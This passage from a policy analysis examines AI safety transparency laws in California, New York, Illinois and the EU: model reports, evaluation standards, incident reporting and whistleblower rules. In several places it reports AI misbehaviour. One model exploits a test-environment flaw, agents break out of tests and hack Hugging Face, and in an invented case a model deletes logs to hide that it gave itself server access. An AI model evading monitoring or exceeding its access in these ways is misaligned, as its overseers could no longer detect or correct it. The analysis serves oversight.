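The minimal report would probably satisfy most of the seven basic items, but it is weaker on the other four. "External experts took part" does not give the extent of their involvement, and "appropriate safeguards" does not identify any steps. But to win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that such a sentence is too short to be a summary.

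Anthropic's entries are much more specific, but some of them depend on other documents. The company treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known biological weapons. It decided that the model falls short of the threshold for novel ones, partly because Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of its weaknesses. Readers need the Mythos 5.1 card to check that conclusion, and in that card Anthropic said it held its judgement "with some uncertainty".

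The rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, also depends on another document. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low" and refers readers to a long chapter in its August *Risk Report* (2026). A one-word rating gives readers little information, but it lets them follow changes over time. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It kept the new rating for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and for Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

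Anthropic also disclosed an unfavorable result. When it tested Opus 5.5 on coding and computer-use tasks without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

The entry on outside evaluators shows why the law asks for the "extent" of their involvement. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that evaluators including METR and Frontier Design had tested the model before release. METR's summary, which also appears in the card, gives much more detail. METR worked without pay and used five tasks, including a budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. It wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not set out to check compliance with any of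 Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

In the card's executive summary, Anthropic describes the outside findings as "consistent with" its own conclusion about AI research. The description is fair, but a hurried reader could mistake it for independent confirmation that the model is below the threshold.

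Other developers publish less than Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, though a short card can still comply with SB 53. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, but long cards can still be unconvincing. Mowshowitz objected that Opus 5 had scored too close to the maximum on Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be informative, and that the company was relying on "vibes" instead.

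### How to judge a test of dangerous abilities

Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answered 60% of the questions on a virology test and concludes that the risk is acceptable. An outsider can't evaluate this claim without knowing more about the test.

Test results depend on which version of the model the testers used. Developers save many snapshots during training, and some keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. If the public version refuses to answer dangerous questions, testers learn that the safeguards worked that time, but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic states which configuration it used in each section and says that results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

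Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability. A model that fails once may succeed with better instructions, more tools or more attempts. If it solves a task one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts, the tools available and the time spent.

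Small samples can make a safeguard look better than it is. If testers attack a filter 20 times and never get through, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because a filter that bad would block all 20 attacks about 5% of the time. After 300 attacks without a failure, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1%.

A percentage change without a starting figure can also mislead. Help Net Security and the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), reported that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5. Exame added that the tests simulated nearly 2,000 scenarios. Neither outlet gave the underlying rate, and an 85% reduction could mean a fall from 200 attempts to 30 or from 20 to 3.

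The report should also give a human baseline for the 60% score in virology. That score would be alarming if specialists scored 40%, but much less so if first-year students scored 80%. For a fair comparison, the people tested should have had enough time and the same internet access as the model.

The developer should also state what result would have crossed its threshold, and should decide this before the test. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5.1 shows what can happen otherwise. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of the model on its ability to run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic then classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. Those are sound reasons to distrust the test, but they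 were also true before anyone saw the score, so a sceptic will wonder whether Anthropic would have been as critical of a reassuring result. Anthropic did publish both the score and its reasons, without which the sceptic could not raise the question.

Finally, readers should know who ran the tests. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself. In-house testers usually have better access and more time, but they work for the company that wants to sell the model. Outsiders are more independent and can find things the company missed. One external partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, which Anthropic disclosed and rated as low severity. Ziosi and her co-authors argue that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem, and unless it does, the "extent" of outside involvement may often be small.

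A report could cover all of these questions and still be misleading if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. According to Exame, Anthropic acknowledged signs that Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Reporting standards and the Transparency Index

McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories, along with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one. McCaslin and colleagues created it because reports often lacked the information a third party would need to vouch for a test's quality.

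*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three frontier model reports from the spring of 2025. Developers had published all three before STREAM existed, so the comparison measures how complete their reporting already was, not whether they followed the standard.

SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed "industry best practices" in their transparency reports but does not require it. STREAM is therefore optional, and its current version does not cover cyberattacks or loss of control. But a large developer could make STREAM binding on itself by promising in its framework to follow it. Outsiders could then show much more easily that a report was inadequate, because they could check it against STREAM's 28 criteria instead of arguing about the meaning of "summary".

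The broader Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including the data used to build them. Bommasani and colleagues launched it in October 2023 with ten developers, whose average score was 37 out of 100. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 provided reports covering 100 indicators. The average rose to 58, with gains of six or seven points in each of three areas: the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

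The average score then fell 18 points, to 40, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The averages are an imperfect measure of change because the group of companies varied between the first two editions, but the drop is large. The researchers finished scoring before SB 53 took effect, so the result shows how companies behaved without the mandate.

The 2025 index found that companies usually disclose some evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but disclose less about four things that would help outsiders judge those evaluations: the methods, third-party involvement, whether others could reproduce the results, and how far the test questions overlap with the training data. Overlap matters because a model can score well on questions it has seen before without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Of these four, SB 53 expressly requires developers to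 report only third-party involvement, so a developer could comply fully without giving outsiders enough information to repeat its tests.

The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a legal minimum could improve the worst reports without improving the average one much.

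### Would more detail help attackers and rivals?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Publishing the questions from a bioweapons test could show people what they need to learn to make such weapons, and publishing the prompts that defeated a filter would help attackers find ways around it. Competitors could also copy the techniques that testers used to get the best performance out of a model.

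These concerns do not justify leaving out most of what a reader needs. The number of attempts in a test, the date of the snapshot and the name of the organisation that ran the test would not help anyone build a weapon. The testers' method is probably the hardest item to publish safely, because a detailed account of how they drew out a dangerous ability would show others how to do the same. A developer could describe the method in general terms, including the hours spent and the types of tools used, and keep the prompts private.

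The remaining sensitive information could go to regulators alone. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with selected organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. SB 53 also lets developers redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

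Confidential sharing means that fewer experts can look for mistakes in a test or suggest a better one. SB 53 also provides no regular channel for it. The risk summaries that a large developer must send to the state concern its internal use of models, and the developer itself keeps whatever it redacts from a public report. To create such a channel, California would have to require developers to hand over the technical details of tests on released models.

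## What record do regulators get that the public does not?

SB 53 gives California officials three kinds of record that the public can't see: summaries of the risk from a company's internal use of its models, reports of critical safety incidents, and disclosures by employees. A company must also keep the full text of anything it redacts from its public documents. Officials can compare what a company says about a model with what the company or its employees wrote earlier.

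The summaries and incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to major disasters. Employees can take their concerns to the Attorney General, among others.

### Six records and who holds them

The table sets out the rules that the California Legislature enacted.

| Record | When it is due | Who holds it | Who may pass it on | Public-records requests |
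|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of the framework | Within 30 days of a material change | Anyone | Anyone | Already public |
| Transparency report | At or before release | Anyone | Anyone | Already public, apart from redactions |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company gives Cal OES in writing | Cal OES | No express provision | Exempt |
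| Critical safety incident report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; for urgent warnings, an appropriate authority such as the police | Cal OES or the Attorney General | Exempt if filed with Cal OES |
| Redacted originals | Kept for five years | The developer | The developer | Not a state record |
| Protected employee disclosure | No deadline | The Attorney General, a federal authority or the company | Cal OES or the Attorney General | State copies exempt |

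Frameworks are public, but the Act does not require companies to keep superseded versions online. Anyone who wants to prove what a company promised in an earlier version will need a dated copy, so regulators would be wise to save each version on the day it appears.

Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know". It may send incident reports and employee disclosures to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the Act does not give it the same permission for the summaries. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for a penalty, therefore has no clear right to see the summaries. State lawyers could argue that an investigator has a need to know, though "personnel" may mean only Cal OES staff.

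Even with incident reports, the Act lets officials choose whether to share them with legislators and the governor, although CalMatters (2025) reported that they would be shared, possibly with redactions. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Under the enacted text, the 24-hour rule applies only when the danger of death or serious injury is imminent, although the National Law Review describes it as covering any incident that involves either. A company has 15 days to report an accident that killed someone but poses no further threat. The company also doesn't have to send the urgent warning to Cal OES, so the agency might hear about the worst emergencies two weeks after the police do.

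The Act's five-year retention rule covers only the information a company has redacted from a published document. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The Act does not require it to keep the test logs, drafts or emails behind a report, which an investigator would most want to read.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

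A frontier developer of any size must report an event if it is one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

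Of the four kinds of incident that count under the law, the first three require a death, an injury or a realised catastrophe. The fourth requires deception but no harm, and the developer has to judge whether the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) leaves out this fourth kind when it says that the law sets a high bar and counts only deaths, injuries and realised catastrophes.

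This leaves out many near misses. A developer whose model breaks out of a test and hacks another company, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, may not have to report it if nobody is hurt, the losses fall far short of $1 billion and the model didn't deceive the developer in the way the law specifies. This is a serious omission in a law meant to collect evidence, because a near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster while doing much less harm.

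The Act's whistleblower provisions, in the Labor Code, define the first kind of incident more broadly. They cover the weights of any foundation model, including one below the computing threshold, and count property damage or loss as well as death and injury. If thieves copy a model's weights and use them to steal $5 million, the theft meets the Labor Code definition but not the one for the company's reports to Cal OES.

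The broader definition affects which employees are protected, but it does not require companies to report anything more. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who guards model weights against ordinary thieves has a good claim to be covered, even if the company would never have to report the theft.

### Which employees can speak up safely?

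Covered employees can disclose information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The company can't retaliate against them for these disclosures or use a contract to prevent them. The list of recipients doesn't include journalists or Cal OES, although anyone may report an incident through the Cal OES portal.

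A large developer must also run an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. It must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response, and give its officers and directors quarterly updates, leaving out any who are accused of wrongdoing in that concern.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, although the National Law Review notes that private parties cannot sue under the rest of the Act. Once the employee shows that illegal retaliation probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order the company to pay her legal fees, and an injunction in her favour stays in force during an appeal.

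The main weakness is that few people qualify. A product engineer who notices a strange log entry is probably not responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so she is probably not covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation, but it does not cover dangers that involve no violation. If she learned that a model was becoming dangerous while the company complied fully with a weak framework, she might not be able to warn the Attorney General as safely as a covered colleague could.

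The July 2025 version of the bill protected contractors as well as employees, but the enacted definition mentions only employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The Act also does not expressly cover former employees, who may be the people most willing to talk.

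### One invented model, one year of filings

Suppose a large developer called Alder is preparing a model called Alder 4. Its filings for the year look like this:

- 10 January: Alder publishes a new framework. Its models may work unsupervised on company code only while a separate system logs their actions. If a model tampers with the logs, Alder will stop using it until the head of safety approves a restart.
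- 31 March: Alder sends Cal OES its first summary. Staff have used Alder 4 internally since February, the catastrophic risk is low, and there is "no evidence that the model has evaded monitoring".
- 5 May: Alder releases the model. The transparency report repeats the March conclusion. Alder redacts two paragraphs on how its monitoring works and keeps the original.
- 30 June: The second summary reports no change.
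- 20 September: Alder files an incident report. On 14 March, during internal use, the model deleted log entries to hide that it had given itself access to a restricted server. Alder says that it discovered this on 8 September.

An official at Cal OES who compares the September report with the March summary will see that they contradict each other. The model evaded monitoring on 14 March, but 17 days later the company told the state that it had no evidence of such evasion.

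This doesn't prove that Alder lied, because the model hid what it had done and the company may honestly have missed it for six months. Whether Alder lied depends on when it learned what the model had done.

In October, a member of the safety team tells the Attorney General that she reported the missing log entries through the anonymous channel on 2 April. If she is right, Alder had a warning a month before the release. Alder's incident report may have been five months late, and the company may have broken its promise to stop using the model. It should also have sent her an update in early May and told its directors about her concern by early July. The Attorney General could sue and ask for those messages and the redacted paragraphs.

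The 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, but the Act does not define "discover", as Mondaq pointed out in January 2026. Alder's lawyers could make a decent case that an employee who finds gaps in a log has not yet discovered a critical safety incident, and that the company discovered one only when it worked out what the model had done.

Small changes to the story would also have made the trail much weaker. If Alder had written in March that risks "remained within acceptable bounds", the September report would have contradicted nothing. If Alder had decided that the deleted entries did not materially increase catastrophic risk, it would have filed no incident report. The crucial records were also split between two agencies. Cal OES had the summaries and the Attorney General had the employee's account, so somebody had to put them together. The public transparency report helps here, because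 the Attorney General can compare it with the employee's account without seeing the confidential summaries.

### Why the state wants companies' evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended a reporting system, modelled on those in aviation and healthcare, to give officials some of what developers know about their models. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a government body would run the system, and reporting incidents would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. SB 53 follows this outline closely, since the public can file reports as well as developers. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.

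The fullest statement of the theory is Carnegie's November 2026 guide to implementing the Act, by Ziosi and her colleagues. They think the evidence dilemma, the choice between regulating too early and too late, has grown more urgent in the year since SB 53 passed, because once hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and her colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

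The state could learn something about each company from one year of filings and see trends after several years. If reports of models deceiving their developers rose from two a year to twenty, while the number of developers stayed the same, legislators would have a much better reason to act than they have now. They would still need to ask whether the number rose because companies had become better at spotting deception or quicker to report it.

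The Carnegie report treats several early choices as especially important because they will shape how California manages risk for years. The state has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how to triage information about incidents. Triage matters even if there are few filings, because somebody has to recognise whether a short account of a deleted log describes a bug or a model that can defeat its developer's controls.

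The report's statement that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims" overstates what SB 53 does. The Act lets the Attorney General sue over false claims, but it gives Cal OES no way to find out whether a claim is true. Ziosi and her co-authors partly concede this when they say that SB 53 should not be the last word and that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state must also prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

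The guide's writing group knows the subject from several sides, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. Since finishing their work on the guide, Michael Chen has joined Cal OES, which collects the records, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, which must file them. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has moved to OpenAI, which must also file.

### What can Cal OES do with the records?

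Cal OES can set up the filing system, review filings, pass on some of the information and write an annual report. The California Legislature gave it no power to demand documents, inspect a company's premises or systems, question staff or impose a fine. If a company's summary is vague, Cal OES can ask for more, but the Act does not oblige the company to answer.

According to the California Assembly's July 2025 analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have put the Attorney General in charge of incident reporting, so the same office would have received the reports and enforced the law. Under the enacted version, Cal OES receives the reports, and a suspicious one leads to a lawsuit only if Cal OES recognises the problem and refers it to the Attorney General. Under either version, the state could get more information through the exchange of evidence once it sued, but officials would first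 need enough evidence to suspect a problem.

The summaries of internal use are the least detailed part of the record. A large developer must send "a summary of any assessment", but the Act does not list what the summary should contain. Officials do not receive the assessment itself, the test results behind it or the names of people who disagreed with it. A company that carries out no assessment in a quarter seems to have nothing to summarise, though skipping an assessment it promised in its framework would be a violation.

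A more basic flaw in incident reports is that the Act does not require the form to ask when the developer discovered the incident, even though the 15-day deadline depends on that date. The form must request only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES could presumably add the question. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to, so the state could be left with an initial account that the company knows to be wrong.

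Another provision could stop California from receiving incident reports at all. Cal OES can designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer can then choose to comply with that instead, even if it doesn't require reports to be sent to California. In September 2026, however, Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) noted that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, so there was no obvious candidate.

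Staffing is also modest. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) describes the governor's budget proposal for 2026–27. Cal OES, whose total staff is 1,914 positions, was to get two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53, with the money going toward building the two filing systems. The Attorney General's Department of Justice was to get eight positions and $2.2 million for the Act. At a hearing on 5 March, the committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open.

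Two capable people could read every filing from a handful of large developers, but they would struggle to investigate one properly, particularly if the company's safety team had spent months on the assessment. The Department of Justice has a larger team and the power to sue, but it receives the summaries only if Cal OES finds a lawful way to share them.

### What has the state received so far?

The duties began on 1 January 2026, before the filing system was ready. At the end of that month, Mondaq reported that Cal OES had not released its official system and was directing companies to contact details on its website. Cal OES has since opened a portal. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the portal, it invites developers to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also use the portal.

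There was no known public count of filings by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about whether companies have complied, because individual filings are confidential and the Act did not require Cal OES to publish any figures during the first year.

The first official figures should appear in the annual reports that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027. These reports will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on disclosures from covered employees. Neither report has to cover the summaries of internal use, so the public may never learn how many the state received or what they contained.

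Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few companies. If Cal OES says that one developer reported a model deceiving its monitors in June, journalists will have a short list of candidates. A cautious office might therefore publish only the total. Breaking it down by the four kinds of incident, and by whether each involved internal use, would be much more useful, and the form already collects that information. A report of zero could mean that nothing went wrong, that the definition excluded what did, or that companies failed to report it.

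In a pending lawsuit, the Attorney General alleged in November 2026 that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. If the allegation is accurate, investigators got the fuller number by dealing with the company directly, which the Act gives Cal OES no power to require.

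In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control without injury. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results on 18 November, including a proposal to expand incident reporting. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the advisers want companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

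These were only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Requiring companies to report loss of control without injury would probably give the state more evidence than shortening the deadline, because companies can now lawfully leave these incidents out. The deadline would still need a definition of "discover". Without one, a company could spend months deciding whether it had discovered an incident and still meet the 48-hour deadline.

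## How do New York, Illinois and the European Union vary the design?

New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53, including its definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. They also fixed some of its weaknesses. Both require developers to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and New York has a regulator that can write new disclosure rules. The European Union's regulator gets much more evidence about each model than any of the three states does, but the public sees less of it.

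The table shows what each regime asks of a large developer. The EU column applies to companies that have signed the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Models above 10^25 operations, unless the provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk; no revenue threshold |
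| Published documents | Framework; transparency report | Same, but the framework must go into "detail" | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, only as far as assessing or reducing the risk requires |
| Confidential documents | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework; full model report; incident reports |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year | None |
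| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on the harm, e.g. 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Regulator | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Rulemaking power | No general power | Can add reporting and publication duties | No general power | Commission can change the computing threshold |
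| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

New York and Illinois also keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent dangers, and in all three states only the Attorney General can sue over the main duties. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the cap on EU fines. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the cap is €600 million, roughly 200 times the most any of the states could seek for a single violation.

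### New York rewrote its law before it took effect

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. This first version went further than SB 53 because it would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), New York's first version applied to frontier models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train.

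Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after negotiating with legislators to amend it later. For three months, New York had a law that was expected to change. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* noted that the signed text allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while Hochul's press release gave $1 million and $3 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, records that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

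The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely resembles SB 53. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and also narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. According to Mondaq, reportable incidents in the December text included the critical failure of a developer's technical or organisational controls and any "unauthorized use" of a model. The attack on Hugging Face might well have qualified. The amended Act uses California's four kinds of incident, so, like California's law, it may not cover such near misses.

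New York's final text (New York State Senate, 2026) sets a stricter standard for the framework than California's law does. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A framework that merely promises to apply appropriate safeguards would be harder to defend in New York. But a company can still describe a weak procedure in detail, and no court has interpreted either state's wording.

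The Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York, even in part. A business that only builds an application on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Accredited New York universities are exempt when they do academic research on AI.

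### What can the new office do?

New York placed its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. This could give the office a steadier source of money than Cal OES has for the two positions in its budget proposal.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its offices in the state, three contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the previous five years, but a publicly traded company need only list owners of 50% or more. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

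Nothing in the Act lets the office refuse a complete statement because it thinks a model is dangerous, so this is only a little like a licence. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

The New York State Senate's text also closes two gaps in California's system. The office may share the confidential summaries of internal-use risk with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, whereas nobody in California has clear authority to share them. A developer that chooses to report incidents under an equivalent federal rule must send New York a copy of each report at the same time, while California lets such a developer stop reporting to the state.

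The rulemaking power may turn out to matter more than either of these. The office can adopt rules to implement the Act, and it can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The Act gives three examples: information about what happened after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. On a fair reading, the office could also make developers:

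- state when they first suspected an incident, which California's form does not have to ask;
- hand over the test results behind a transparency report, in confidence;
- explain why they changed a threshold before they release the next model.

Because the office's extra power concerns information, it would have more trouble justifying a rule that set a maximum failure rate for safeguards or delayed a release. New York can still respond to a new kind of evasion without waiting for another bill. But developers can't tell from the statute alone what they will eventually have to disclose.

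### Which Illinois duties start in 2027?

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Law firms disagree about how much of the Illinois act takes effect in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says that "many substantive compliance obligations" begin that year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only "certain obligations", including the audit, begin then.

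The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports Latham. It gives a 2028 date to only two duties: having a framework (which means writing it, publishing it and complying with it) and hiring the auditor. The rest of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that day a large developer must:

- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model;
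- send the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours;
- file a disclosure statement, and renew it every year;
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- respect the Act's protections for whistleblowers.

Illinois won't require a framework until 2028, yet a transparency report in 2027 must summarise the assessments that the company carried out under its framework. This hardly matters for companies that already have a framework for California, because the two states define the term in the same way.

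It is less clear whether Illinois could penalise such a company in 2027 for breaking its California framework. The penalty section has no start date of its own and covers any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". But the duty to comply begins in 2028, so the company would have a good defence.

Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Act does not prescribe common fields or units, so researchers may not be able to combine every company's results in one table, and a company could still post vague sentences in a machine-readable file.

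Illinois's whistleblower rules are a more definite improvement. In California, a product engineer who doesn't manage safety incidents has weaker protection if she reports a danger that doesn't involve a violation of law. Illinois kept California's special protections for safety staff and let them report directly to the agency that receives the companies' filings. For everyone else, Illinois left its general Whistleblower Act in place, which protects any employee who warns a government agency, in good faith, of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

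### When does the 72-hour clock start?

California's reporting deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, a term the law does not define. This may let a company choose when the deadline begins, in which case a short deadline would achieve little. Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

In the invented case of Alder, a safety employee reported missing log entries in April, five months before the date the company gave for its discovery. An Illinois court would ask what Alder had reason to believe in April. Alder could still argue that missing entries suggest a software fault as much as a deceptive model, but it couldn't extend the deadline by investigating slowly.

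New York uses the same reasonable-belief test and adds an alternative, "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred". Because "or" joins the two, a company might claim that it can wait for whichever comes later. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless. The new office could also rule it out in advance.

### What must developers give the European Union?

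The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm that are specific to models at or near the frontier. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such risks.

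The European Commission released a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to show how companies can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test.

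Companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance another way.

A framework under the Code must cover several things that SB 53 leaves out. The developer must state and justify its criteria for accepting a risk, including risk tiers and the safeguards each one requires. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It must say when during development it will run lighter tests, so that it doesn't leave all its testing until just before launch. Every update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why, whereas California requires a justification only for material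 changes.

The Code also covers a wider range of harm. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 doesn't list manipulation, and it counts the other three only if the possible harm reaches its casualty or damage threshold.

The EU's counterpart to the transparency report is the model report, which the AI Office receives before the model goes on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its main contents as the identification, analysis and mitigation of systemic risks. The Code's seventh commitment requires the developer to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion. The developer must also give the results of all relevant tests and explain how it scored them, how it drew out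 the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the model compared with humans. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs.

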